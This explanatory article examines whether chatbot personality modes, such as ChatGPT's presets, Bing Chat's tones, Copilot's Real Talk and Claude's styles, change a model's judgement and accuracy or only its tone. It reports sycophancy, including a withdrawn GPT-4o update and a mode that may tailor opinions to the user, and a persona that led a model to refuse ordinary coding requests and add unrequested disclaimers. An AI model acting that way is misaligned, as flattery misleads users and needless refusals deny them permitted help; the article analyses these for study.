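# Personality Modes in Chatbots: Do They Change Reasoning or Only Style?

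## What a personality mode is and what it could change

A personality mode is a setting that gives a chatbot's replies a particular character, such as friendly, cynical, formal or terse. The user or the business running the chatbot picks the character, and the underlying language model normally receives that choice as a few lines of written instructions. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines a personality on its help pages as the style and tone of the replies, and says that changing it does not alter what ChatGPT can or cannot do. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona more broadly, as a pattern of behaviour that can alter judgement, confidence, recommendations and refusals as well as tone. Researchers have to test a given mode to learn which description fits it, because of how chatbots produce text.

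### How the setting reaches the model

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) that might come next. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) write this as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of the next token given all the tokens so far, called the context. Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the context and runs the model again. A reply of two hundred words takes a few hundred of these steps.

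In a chatbot, the user types a message, the model generates text until its reply is complete, and the user types again. Before the first message, the company or operator places instructions, called the system prompt, at the top of the context, usually out of the user's sight. The model processes these instructions with every message. A persona is a described character, role or set of traits that a model is told to adopt, and a personality mode is a persona that a product offers as a setting. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) confirms that one ChatGPT personality used a system prompt and quotes part of it, which describes the model as an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor".

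A description at the top of the page affects what comes later because the model generates a plausible continuation of the whole text. Shanahan and colleagues explain that if the opening lines introduce a sarcastic assistant, the most likely continuation is something such a character would write. A model without a description still has a character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that companies' later training shapes a default character, which they call the Assistant, and that users mostly deal with that character.

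### Why "style only" needs evidence

Call the persona text p, the question q and the answer a. The reply is then a draw from P(a | p, q). Since the answer is a sequence of tokens a₁ to a_T, its probability is a product:

P(a | p, q) = P(a₁ | p, q) × P(a₂ | p, q, a₁) × … × P(a_T | p, q, a₁ … a_T₋₁)

The model conditions every token it generates on the persona, including the words of a greeting, a "yes" or "no", a digit in a sum, and the "but" that opens a caveat. It has no separate channel for tone. The persona can also affect the verdict indirectly. Even if it only made the first few words more enthusiastic, those words would still be in the context from which the model generates the verdict.

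For a mode to change only style, a much stronger condition must hold. Let c(a) be the content of an answer a with its tone removed. Then P(c(a) | p, q) must equal P(c(a) | q) for every question q, so that the model gives the same recommendations and makes the same mistakes, in the same proportions, with or without the persona. Training might bring a model close to this, but the set-up does not guarantee it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a small set of hard rules that neither users nor developers can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. Because those defaults can be overridden, the equality is not meant to hold for them under every instruction.

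Persona texts often address content, too. One of the sample personality prompts that OpenAI publishes for developers tells the model not to agree with claims that conflict with evidence, and to ask clarifying questions instead of guessing. The accompanying guide lists "decision-making style" among the things that personality instructions control, which is hard to reconcile with the help page's account.

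A persona does not necessarily have a large effect. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026), a librarian persona in the system prompt stopped Anthropic's Opus model from producing code in a fifth of cases and led it to add disclaimers in most, but had practically no effect on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system-level instructions, found similar disagreement. Some studies reported that personas have minimal influence on content, and one suggested that their effects may be largely random.

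### Four kinds of change

An invented example helps separate the possible effects. A user with enough savings to cover six months of living costs asks a chatbot whether to quit their job and open a bakery. The chatbot has a friendly mode and a blunt mode.

Suppose the friendly reply is "What a lovely plan! Six months is a thin cushion, though, so I'd keep the job until you have regular customers", and the blunt one is "Don't quit yet. Six months is thin. Get regular customers first." The two replies have the same content and differ only in *wording*, which covers tone, vocabulary, humour, length and formatting. A reader could check this by listing the claims and recommendations in each reply and seeing that the lists match.

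Suppose the friendly mode first asks whether anyone else depends on the user's income and waits for a reply, while the blunt mode answers at once. The modes then differ in *conversational conduct*, which is what the model does in the exchange, such as asking questions, volunteering caveats, or withholding an answer so that the user can try. An observer can count these acts without judging whether the advice is good. The librarian persona's refusals are also conversational conduct, since a model that declines to write code may still be able to write it.

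*Judgement* is the conclusion reached, the confidence attached to it and the weight given to evidence. It changes if the friendly mode recommends opening the bakery and the blunt mode recommends against it. It also changes, less visibly, if both recommend waiting but one expresses near certainty and the other serious doubt, or if one counts the user's enthusiasm as a reason to expect success. Evidence of a change would be a difference between the modes in how often each recommendation appears over many replies to the same question, or in the stated odds of failure. There is no answer to check these recommendations against, so such a difference does not by itself show that one mode is more accurate.

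Testing accuracy requires a question with a checkable answer, such as how long the user's savings will last. Say the user has $18,000, spends $3,000 a month and expects the bakery to bring in $1,000 a month from the start. The monthly shortfall is $2,000, so the money lasts nine months. *Competence* is how often the model answers questions of this kind correctly. A mode lowers competence if it leads to more wrong answers, such as "six months", over a large set of these questions. "Persona prompts on tests of knowledge and mathematics" covers the measurements.

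Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or independent judgement, can fall under more than one of these kinds. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits a popular definition to Sharma and colleagues, who described responses that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) treats it as a failure at the boundary between getting on with the user and keeping to the evidence. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) makes a distinction that is more useful here, between substantive and social sycophancy. Substantive sycophancy is a shift in the model's judgement towards the user's view. Social sycophancy covers excessive praise, validation and going along with the user's framing, and it need not involve any change in the underlying judgement. If the friendly mode praises the bakery excessively but still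 advises keeping the job, its sycophancy may be only social. If its advice changes when the same user, with the same finances, sounds more excited, the sycophancy is substantive.

### The baseline, and the trouble with single replies

Suppose the friendly mode recommends quitting in 30 out of 100 replies and the blunt mode in 10. To tell which mode changed the model's recommendations, we need a no-persona baseline, which is the same model answering the same questions without any persona instruction. If the baseline is 11 in 100, the friendly mode accounts for nearly all of the gap. The baseline is only a reference point, because it reflects the default character that the company trained, which may itself be too encouraging.

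Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) used this design in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*. They wrote the user's side of 100 conversations, each 100 turns long, and replayed these scripts to three models under three conditions: a default with no persona prompt, a sarcastic persona and a cold one. This produced 90,000 replies. Because the user's lines were the same in every condition, differences between conditions could be attributed to the system prompt. However, a real person might respond differently to a sarcastic chatbot than to a warm one, and a fixed script cannot capture the effects of that difference. An AI judge scored the replies for features such as empathic language, negative emotion and refusal, so the study provides evidence about wording and conduct but little evidence about competence.

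Even with a baseline, one reply per condition is not enough, because a model's replies to the same message vary randomly. *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) measured this variation across 1,000 conversations. An AI judge compared two replies that a model had generated to the same message with no persona, and found the same content in only 59.6% of cases. When one of the replies came from a model with a style persona, the figure was 40.0%. Content therefore differed in 60% of pairs with the persona, but it also differed in about 40% without it, so the persona accounts for only about 20 percentage points. That is still a substantial effect, given that the instructions told the model to keep every fact the answer needed, though the result rests on one judge, and different content is not necessarily worse.

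The same caution applies to the sample replies on OpenAI's help page. When asked for quick advice before a presentation, the default personality recommends a slow breath and eye contact, and the efficient one recommends choosing a core message and repeating it. The advice differs, not just the tone, but with one sample of each, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the personality.

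### A hard case: the concise mode

A shorter reply differs only in wording if it keeps the same content, and a concise mode may cut some of that content. Suppose it cuts the bakery reply to "Keep your job for now." If it removed only a cheerful opening, the wording changed. If it removed a warning to sort out health insurance before resigning, the conduct changed, because the model no longer includes a caveat the user didn't ask for. If it removed "unless you already have orders lined up", the advice became unconditional and more confident, which is a change in judgement as far as anyone can observe.

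A style instruction to be brief could directly lower a model's competence by shortening its working. When a model writes out that $3,000 minus $1,000 leaves $2,000, that result enters the context, and the model can use it in the division that follows. An instruction to be brief may remove this intermediate step, so that the model has to produce the final figure without it.

Tests suggest that asking a model to be brief can make its answers less accurate, though the effect varies by model. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models questions based partly on false or satirical stories, under neutral system prompts and under ones that asked for concise answers. They used several phrasings of each prompt so that no single sentence could drive the result. Asking for concise answers significantly affected 11 of the models and reduced their resistance to misinformation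 by up to 20%. The researchers think this happens because rejecting a false premise takes more words. In *BenchOverflow* (2026), a reminder to be concise also lowered the share of fully correct answers, but for several models those answers became partly correct instead, which suggests missing detail more than failed reasoning.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a commercial case. In April 2026 the company added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, that limited text between actions to 25 words and final replies to 100 unless the task needed more. The line did not mention reasoning or quality, and several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, and on one of them two models scored 3% lower with the line in place. The company removed the line four days after releasing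 it.

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found instead that short answers raised the accuracy of large models by 26 percentage points. Hakim measured this gain on 115 of 1,485 problems, selected because small models did better on them than large ones. Brevity may well help on problems where large models already do badly, possibly because they over-elaborate, but the result gives no estimate for the other 1,370. Even on the selected problems, accuracy fell when the prompt forbade all working.

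Whether a concise style is applied to the prompt or the reply also matters. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) tested a clipped "caveman" style separately on users' prompts and on models' replies. Compressing the prompts sharply reduced accuracy, and it raised costs because the models wrote longer replies. A fair test of a concise mode therefore shortens only the replies.

### Visible reasoning text

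Many current models generate reasoning text before replying, and some products display it or a summary of it. This text is made of tokens like any other, so the answer that follows depends on it. A bug in Claude Code accidentally demonstrated this in March 2026. According to Anthropic's report, the bug kept deleting earlier reasoning from some conversations, and users noticed that the tool had become forgetful and repetitive and made odd choices.

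The persona is also in the context while the model writes out its reasoning, so a sarcastic mode may produce sarcastic reasoning. "Two thousand a month into eighteen thousand is nine, as any abacus could tell you" and "Let's see! $18,000 divided by $2,000 gives us 9 months" are worded very differently but contain the same calculation. Showing that a mode changed how the model reached an answer would require a difference in the steps, such as another method, an option never considered, or a check left out. Matching text wouldn't show that the reasoning was the same, because much of the computation takes place in the network's internal activations and never appears as words.

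### Settings that resemble a personality mode

Extending the notation above to P_θ(a | p, m, q) helps distinguish a personality mode from other options in a settings menu. Here θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, and m stands for stored information about the user. Switching personality changes p, while choosing another model replaces θ and could change everything the system can do.

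User memory and custom instructions change m. OpenAI describes them as a way to record a person's role, preferences and details to keep for later conversations. They can interfere with a mode, since a saved preference for serious replies may make a playful personality less playful. A careful comparison therefore holds them constant or switches them off.

A reasoning-effort setting controls how much reasoning the model generates before it answers, without changing its personality. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium. Its own tests had shown slightly weaker results and much shorter waits, but it reversed the change after complaints. If a product paired a "quick and casual" personality with low effort, any loss of accuracy might come from the lower effort rather than the casual tone.

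Fine-tuning is further training that changes θ. Marks and colleagues describe the difference between prompting and fine-tuning in terms of probability, with a prompt conditioning a predictive model on some text and later training adjusting the model's parameters. A company can produce a cheerful assistant by either method. If it deletes a cheerful prompt, the next new conversation starts without it, but cheerfulness trained into the weights stays until further training removes it. In practice companies combine the two methods, because they also train models to follow their personality prompts well. OpenAI found that training for one such personality had altered replies generated without its prompt, which means the no-persona baseline had also shifted.

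## ChatGPT's personality menu

ChatGPT's personality setting grew partly out of complaints about flattery. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the chatbot overly agreeable, and in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* the company promised features that would give users more control over the chatbot's behaviour.

OpenAI added four presets in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. BGR's *GPT-5 Makes ChatGPT More Useful With These 3 Major Upgrades* described them as Cynic (sarcastic and dry), Robot (precise and direct), Listener (warm and laid-back) and Nerd (playful and curious). Fortune (2025) wrote that they would make the chatbot feel more natural and better suited to the occasion. Çıtak (2025), in *GPT-5 debuts with new ChatGPT personalities to curb sycophancy*, reported that they were also an attempt to reduce excessive agreeability. A drier tone may remove the compliments, but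 to stop the model from endorsing a bad plan, a preset must also change what the model concludes.

OpenAI expanded the set of personalities with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.1 Model With New Personalization Options*, Listener became Friendly, Robot became Efficient, Cynic and Nerd became Cynical and Nerdy, and OpenAI added Professional, Candid and Quirky. TechRadar's *ChatGPT 5.1 is smarter, nicer, and better* explained that a new tone now applied immediately in every conversation, whereas users had previously needed to start a new chat. A clean comparison of presets still needs a new chat for each one, because earlier replies stay in the context after a switch and the model continues from them as well as from the new instructions.

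In December 2025 OpenAI added separate controls, which it calls characteristics, for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji. Each can be set to "more", "default" or "less". TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* connected the controls to complaints that GPT-5 lacked warmth.

By September 2026 the help page listed Default and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI had withdrawn Nerdy for reasons covered in "The Nerdy preset and the spread of goblins in ChatGPT". In October, Komando (2026) counted five settings that control how ChatGPT talks (*These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*), consistent with one base style and four characteristics. With seven base styles and three options for each characteristic, there are 7 × 3⁴ = 567 combinations before users add their own instructions.

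### How a preset combines with other instructions

Saved preferences can weaken a preset, and OpenAI says that requests made during a conversation can also adjust or obscure its traits. The preset is therefore a default that more specific instructions can override.

Its position in the system prompt would suggest the opposite. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority (OpenAI, 2025). Fixed root rules come first, followed by system messages from OpenAI, developers' instructions and users' requests. Guidelines come last, and context alone can override them. If a system prompt simply ordered the model to be sarcastic, that order would outrank a user's request to stop.

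One way around the problem is to write exceptions for the user into the higher-ranking prompt, as OpenAI does in the sample prompts it publishes for developers. The Professional prompt asks for business grammar unless the user explicitly directs otherwise, and the Efficient prompt rules out conversational language unless the user starts it.

The exemption for code, emails, social media posts and résumés works in much the same way. An email goes to somebody else under the user's name, and a program has to run, so a person who enjoys banter in the chat will rarely want it in either. In OpenAI's example, a user who has selected Friendly asks for Python code to calculate shipping costs and should get plain, working code. In the developer samples, this exemption is another sentence in the persona prompt, which tells the model not to force the personality onto written artifacts. The model may not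 follow that instruction well, since the rest of the persona stays in the context while it writes the code.

A persona can also affect code without making it chatty. The Efficient prompt includes an instruction not to add features that the user hasn't requested. OpenAI's help page may show such an effect in its sample replies to a request for a space-themed text adventure. The Default reply lists saving and loading, keyboard shortcuts and optional combat. The Cynical reply lists combat and multiple endings but no saving, and the Friendly reply includes saving and a small parser for typed commands. These replies are the models' introductions to the games, not the games themselves, and two runs under the same preset might differ as much.

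### The style-only claim

OpenAI says on its help page that ChatGPT keeps the same abilities and safety rules whichever personality the user picks, and that the choice only guides how ChatGPT communicates. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, said much the same about GPT-5.1 in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI reboots ChatGPT experience with GPT-5.1 after mixed reviews of GPT-5*. She said the model has the same capabilities under every option, while the style of its responses differs.

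The first part is nearly guaranteed by how presets work. Choosing one doesn't change the model's weights, so whatever the model can do under one preset it can in principle do under another. But its competence may still differ, because it might solve the same problem 90 times in 100 under one set of instructions and 80 times under another. Safety may differ too. Even if the rules are identical, the model may follow them more reliably under some presets than others.

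The second part is harder to defend, even by OpenAI's description of the menu. OpenAI tells users to expect an occasional clarifying question from Friendly, clear warnings about risks and gaps from Candid, and occasional citations from Efficient. These are all ways of behaving in a conversation. Efficient also gives the answer before the reasoning, so the written steps can't inform the answer. A model that has already produced reasoning text before its reply would lose less from this order.

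OpenAI's guide for developers goes further, listing "decision-making style" among the things that personality instructions help control. OpenAI advises developers against treating personality as "aesthetic polish" and calls it an "operational lever". It also says its Fact-Based prompt "clamps hallucinations", meaning that the model invents fewer facts. That would make the model more competent, but the guide has no figures to support the claim.

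The guide covers prompts for developers' own applications, and ChatGPT's presets may use different text, but the two seem closely related. OpenAI says the developer personalities are similar to the presets, describes Professional in identical words in both places, and calls both Fact-Based and Candid "direct and encouraging", with "clear next steps".

The two accounts can be partly reconciled. The guide recommends limiting a personality to how the agent responds and leaving out task logic, so "decision-making style" might mean only whether the agent asks before it proceeds. The Fact-Based prompt doesn't fit this reading, because its instructions bear directly on judgement. It rules out agreement against the evidence, and it tells the model to call out missing evidence and to prefer qualified statements over absolute ones.

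### Reading the sample replies

OpenAI's help page shows how each of the seven base styles replies to nine prompts. Two of the prompts ask for an assessment, which makes them the most useful for testing the claim. In one, the user says somebody read their message an hour ago, then asks, "Am I overthinking this?" In the other, the user asks whether they could teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket.

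| Base style | The unanswered message | The raccoon |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Calls the worry normal and gives no direct verdict | "Technically… maybe" |
| Professional | Yes, probably overthinking | Might touch, hold or drag a racket on cue |
| Friendly | Probably overthinking | Could try; at best it smacks at balls for treats |
| Candid | Probably overthinking | "Not really", at least not as the user pictures it |
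| Quirky | Implies overthinking; the silence means roughly nothing | Might hold a racket, but using it is another matter |
| Efficient | Nobody can conclude anything without more data | "Possible but limited"; could hold a racket or tap a ball |
| Cynical | Implies overthinking; offers several harmless explanations | "Technically" yes, but swinging a racket is "pushing it" |

Efficient's reply about the message conflicts with Friendly's and Candid's less than it first appears, because the user asked both whether they are worrying too much and what the silence means. Efficient answers the question about the silence, but it also tells the user that they are "assuming intent from silence", which is close to a "yes" on worrying too much. Candid answers "probably" on the overthinking and "unknown, not negative" on the silence, so its reply is close to Efficient's.

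The Efficient and Friendly replies differ more substantially. The Friendly reply presents a busy life as a likelier reason for the delay than the user being ignored, while the Efficient reply favours no explanation. This is a difference in judgement, because the two replies express different levels of confidence based on the same evidence. If the user was in fact being ignored, the Friendly reply would have given them false comfort, while the Efficient reply would have given them fair warning. But the Friendly reply may be right about the odds, since most people who take an hour to reply are probably just busy.

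The opening words of the replies about the raccoon suggest quite different chances of success. "Possible but limited" sounds the most hopeful, "technically… maybe" less so, and "not really" close to a no. The full replies differ much less, because none of the seven suggests that the raccoon would play tennis and most allow that it could hold or handle a racket. Efficient and Candid may well be describing the same outcome but answering different versions of the question, one about using a racket at all and the other about using it properly.

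The raccoon replies differ more in their reasons than in their verdicts. In Efficient's reply, the obstacle is the raccoon's body, which has too little shoulder rotation, arm length and muscle power. In Friendly's, it is the animal's lack of interest in technique. Cynical's reply casts doubt on its fine motor skills, while Default's and Efficient's both treat its dexterous paws as an advantage. A user who accepted Friendly's explanation might try better treats, while one who accepted Efficient's would see no point. Weighing evidence is part of judgement, so the raccoon replies differ in judgement even where their conclusions agree.

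Differences in behavior are easier to find. After answering the question about the message, Professional offers to read what the user sent and Candid tells them to do something else, while Efficient does neither. Efficient's reply to the request for presentation advice is also the only one of the seven that doesn't mention breathing. Efficient therefore seems to be the outlier, which a comparison with Default alone could not have shown.

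The presets change ChatGPT's wording roughly as OpenAI promises, but less consistently. With Cynical, ChatGPT says that plants eating sunlight is "frankly showing off", and with Efficient, it lists the inputs and outputs of photosynthesis. But with Professional, which OpenAI describes as formal, it rules out "a furry little Serena Williams", and with Default, described as clear and neutral, it calls the text adventure a "space romp" and adds a rocket emoji.

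The samples contain very little evidence about competence. Only the questions about ants and photosynthesis have settled answers, and both are easy. All seven replies correctly say that some ants farm fungi. Only the Quirky reply adds that ants were doing this while dinosaurs were still around, which is doubtful because biologists usually date the start of ant farming to about the time the dinosaurs died out, or later. A playful style invites embellishments, which can be false, but one doubtful claim is too little evidence to estimate an error rate.

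### Warmth and completeness

The characteristics also have sample replies, which allow a tighter comparison because each pair varies only one setting. All the samples in OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* answer the same request for tips on preparing for a job interview. OpenAI's stated aim for reduced warmth and reduced enthusiasm is to make the tone calmer or more neutral while keeping the same length and completeness.

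The tips differ within some pairs of samples. The warmer reply has three (prepare a few strong stories, practise aloud and show curiosity about the team), while the less warm one has five, including researching the company and confirming the logistics. The enthusiasm pair differs in the same way, with three tips in the more enthusiastic version and five in the calmer one. The two emoji samples and the two formatting samples each cover the same five topics: the company, stories, practice, questions and logistics.

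In OpenAI's own examples, encouragement takes up room that advice could have filled. OpenAI seems to have written or selected these sentences to show a tone, and two pairs are too few to show whether the product usually behaves this way. A researcher could test for the pattern by generating several hundred replies at each setting, holding the length constant, and counting the distinct recommendations.

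TechRadar ran a small informal trial in December 2025, telling ChatGPT under different settings that Christmas was a few days away. With Friendly selected and warmth and enthusiasm turned up, the reply was festive and ended with a question. With Professional selected and both turned down, the reply was calmer but still reassuring, and it also ended with a question. A combination of warm, enthusiastic and cynical settings produced jokes about panicking shops and no question. The reviewer concluded that the controls have an immediate effect. The replies support that conclusion for wording, but the trial did not test accuracy, because a remark about Christmas has no correct answer.

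OpenAI's samples have a similar limit. The company presents them as showing how the same request "can sound different", so it had reason to choose replies with distinct voices. It prints one reply per preset, without stating the model version or the number of attempts. Several replies are cut off before their main content. Default's reply about the raccoon stops before listing the challenges, and Professional's stops before the explanation it introduces. A verdict missing from an excerpt may have appeared in the full reply. The user asserts nothing false in any of the nine prompts, so the samples don't directly test whether a warmer preset accepts false claims more easily.

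### What the Model Spec lets a personality change

The Model Spec lets presets change more than the help page suggests. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI made a commitment that customisation in ChatGPT should never override any principle above the guideline level. That left the guidelines themselves unprotected, including three that go well beyond tone. One was about expressing uncertainty when that would affect what the user does, and another was about clarifying questions. The third was about mentioning when a conversation seemed to conflict with the user's long-term goals, which could include gently correcting factual errors. A preset could weaken all three without breaking OpenAI's commitment, and this would change how much confidence the model expresses and what it volunteers.

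The same edition explains why the first of these matters by ranking outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By that ranking, a blunt preset that removes hedges improves the reply when the model is right and makes it worse when the model is wrong. Whether the user gains depends on how often the model is right on that kind of question, and on whether the preset removes hedges that reflected real uncertainty.

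OpenAI took a firmer position on flattery. When a user wants a critique, the model should behave like a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise".

OpenAI reorganised the Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the new edition is meant to help models use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. An earlier edition prescribed a warm, empathetic default manner and gave guidance on formatting (OpenAI, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*). The 2026 edition drops most of the detailed style guidance and lets style adapt to what people prefer (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

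Honesty does not adapt in the same way. The five values include honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America summarises as truthfulness about what the model knows, what it does and where it is uncertain. The model should also approach questions objectively unless the user explicitly asks it to take a perspective, and it should not infer such a request from what it thinks the user wants to hear. This implies that a user who picks Friendly from the personality menu is asking for warmth rather than agreement.

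Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions line by line and found the chain of command essentially unchanged. Guidelines are still weak defaults that context can displace. The red-line principles are also unchanged, and the 2025 edition listed the commitment on customisation under that heading. Under new guidance on context, the model should use a person's history to adjust its replies without letting it override the details of the current request. This is consistent with the help page's account of how memories and presets combine.

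When OpenAI retired style guidance from the Spec, it dropped whole sections asking the model to be curious and to love humanity. Mowshowitz objects that these are not stylistic preferences. The objection has some force for curiosity, because a curious model may ask questions and pursue possibilities that an incurious one would ignore. OpenAI could answer that the new value of care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, covers part of what the old sections asked for. Even so, OpenAI's decision to classify those sections as style guidance does not settle whether they affected only style.

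The Spec is also a statement of aims. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" it. The Spec's rule against telling people what they want to hear is therefore no evidence that Friendly and Candid obey it equally well.

Finding out whether ChatGPT's presets change reasoning or only style would require measurement. No published comparison of the presets on accuracy or sycophancy has come to light, although one may exist. OpenAI already has much of what it would need to make one. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) announced a set of tests for how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec, which covers honesty and factuality as well as personality and style. OpenAI could run those tests under each of the seven base styles, with memory off and the characteristics at their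 default settings, and compare the scores. Adding questions in which the user confidently states something false would also test for sycophancy.

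## Mode switches in Bing, Copilot, Claude, Gemini, Alexa and Grok

ChatGPT's presets don't change the model's weights, so they work through instructions. A mode switch in another assistant may also send the question to a different model, give the model different tools, such as web search or image generation, or change how the software picks each token. Users see only a label such as "Creative" or "Sassy", and companies rarely explain what the switch changes.

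### Sampling temperature

Temperature is a number, T, that the operator sets to make the random draw of each token more or less predictable. The model gives every candidate token i a score zᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose three candidate words have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at T = 1. Lowering T to 0.5 changes these to about 78%, 20% and 2%, so the software picks the most likely word more often. Raising T to 2 changes them to about 47%, 33% and 19%, so it picks less likely words more often. As T approaches zero, the probability of picking the most likely word approaches 100%.

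Temperature can therefore affect competence as well as wording. A lower temperature makes the model more consistent, whether its most likely answer is right or wrong. If the 60% candidate is the correct digit in a sum, lowering T to 0.5 raises the chance of a correct digit from 60% to 78%. If the correct digit is the 30% candidate, the same change lowers its chance to 20%.

4D (2025), which makes tools for building business software, tells developers that temperature is the main way to control both the style and the reliability of a model's output. Microsoft's *Model selection and temperature settings*, a guide for people who build prompts into business applications, describes temperature and the choice of model as separate settings. A mode menu in a consumer product could change both at once, along with the prompt.

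### Bing Chat's three tones

Bing Chat, which Microsoft added to its search engine in early 2023, is the clearest case of a tone switch that changed more than tone. Mok reports in *Bing's AI chatbot now has three different conversation styles* that its early replies disturbed many users. Microsoft responded by adding a choice of Creative, Balanced and Precise. In announcing these "chat tones", Microsoft said that Precise gave shorter answers focused on search, Creative gave longer and more descriptive ones, and Balanced fell in between.

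Search Engine Roundtable's *How Bing Thinks About The Bing Chat Modes* (2023) quoted a March 2023 summary by Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, that described the tones in terms of speed and accuracy as well. He said Balanced was the fastest and suited common tasks such as search, while Creative was slower and more expressive. Precise was the "most factual, minimizing conjectures", and making fewer conjectures changes what the chatbot asserts.

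In August 2023 Parakhin disclosed that the tones also used different models. Creative and Precise ran entirely on GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, while Balanced used several models, including GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Bing Chat offers 100% GPT-4 in creative and precision modes*. If Precise answered a question correctly and Balanced did not, the difference might have come entirely from the models rather than the instruction to be precise. Comparing Creative with Precise would have been fairer, since both used GPT-4, but they may have differed in other ways. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat / Microsoft Copilot Mode Usage*, for instance, the blogger associated image generation with Creative. The same post reported Parakhin's estimate that 60–70% of people used Balanced, which was the default and the only mode that did not always run on GPT-4, and about 15% used each of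 the others.

Some users guessed at the time that the modes differed only in temperature, with Precise set low and Creative set high. Microsoft didn't mention temperature in its announcement, so the guess remains unconfirmed. Mok tried five basic questions in each mode and found the results "pretty inconsistent" with the advertised tones. Five questions are too few to measure accuracy, but the trial suggests that the labels didn't reliably predict even the wording of the answers.

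### Copilot's Real Talk

Microsoft later renamed Bing Chat to Copilot. Microsoft's *Human-centered AI* (2025) introduced a conversation style called Real Talk, which the company said "challenges assumptions with care" and "adapts to your vibe". Challenging an assumption involves judging that it may be wrong, so Microsoft was offering more than a change of tone. It also said that Copilot in general was meant to be supportive without being sycophantic and would sometimes push back, so it is hard to know how much of this behaviour was specific to Real Talk.

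Windows Latest's *Microsoft drops Copilot's Real Talk* (2026) describes a display of the mode's reasoning that the reporter could open. It included a "depth" attribute with values such as "standard" and "compressed". Microsoft would not explain the attribute, which the reporter took to mean emotional depth. It could have been a line in the prompt or a setting for the amount of reasoning, and the setting would be much more likely to affect accuracy.

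Real Talk also drew heavily on Copilot's memory of the user. When the reporter, who likes to experiment with versions of Windows, asked for its opinion on AI in Windows, it criticised Microsoft. The reporter found this natural, given what Copilot knew about him, but the mode may have been matching its opinion to the user while sounding independent. A tester could check this by asking the same question from an account whose memory described an enthusiastic Microsoft customer. If the criticism disappeared, the apparent candour would be a form of substantive sycophancy.

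Microsoft withdrew Real Talk by March 2026, saying that the mode had always been an experiment and that it would build what it had learned into Copilot more broadly. Round Cat Rawlins (2026) complained in a Microsoft forum post, *Request to Restore Real Talk Mode in Copilot*, that ordinary Copilot could not replace it. The user said that Real Talk had admitted gaps in its knowledge, exposed flaws in arguments and questioned its own assumptions. These are changes in conduct and judgement, but the account relies on one admirer's memory. If Microsoft has since moved default Copilot towards Real Talk, the no-persona baseline has changed too, and nobody outside the company can now compare Real Talk with the earlier default.

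Microsoft does not appear to have replaced the style menu. It tells users of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version built around its office software, to customise replies by writing their own instructions and relying on Copilot's memory. On 18 August 2026, Microsoft began moving personal users of the separate Copilot app to an updated one that combines chat with its office tools, and its guide to the change mentions no conversation styles. *Microsoft retires its AI companion from Copilot Voice* (Noorali, 2026) reports that Microsoft also withdrew Mico, an animated character, from Copilot's voice mode that month but kept it as a tutor in an educational feature.

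### Claude's styles become skills

Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had a more conventional menu of Formal, Concise and Explanatory presets, and could also generate custom styles from samples of a user's writing. Anthropic's announcement, *Tailor Claude’s responses to your personal style*, described styles as ways to match a person's preferred tone and structure. But it also cited GitLab, a software company, as using them to standardise "communication and decision-making", which goes beyond tone.

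According to Anthropic's *Configure and use styles*, a newly selected style in Claude applied to retries as well as new messages. A user could therefore compare styles informally by asking a question once in a fresh chat and regenerating the reply several times under each style.

Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* distinguished styles from account-wide and project instructions, which also customised Claude's replies. If a user asked for caveats in their account instructions but chose the Concise style, which discouraged extra text, the reply would depend on both.

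Anthropic is removing the styles menu. *Styles are moving to skills* explains that the Formal, Concise and Explanatory presets will disappear, while a learning preset and users' custom styles will become skills, which are saved instructions that a user can call up with a command. A style named "concise pirate", for example, becomes "/concise-pirate-style". If the migration leaves someone with more than 30 skills, Anthropic disables the excess to keep the prompt from "bloating", which indicates that skills take up room in the prompt. Another version of the page says that all migrated styles are disabled until users turn them on.

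Anthropic is more explicit about output styles, the equivalent feature in Claude Code. It says in the documentation that they modify the system prompt and "change how Claude responds, not what Claude knows". This promise is narrower than OpenAI's and easier to defend, but "how Claude responds" could include which facts it uses and how carefully it checks its work.

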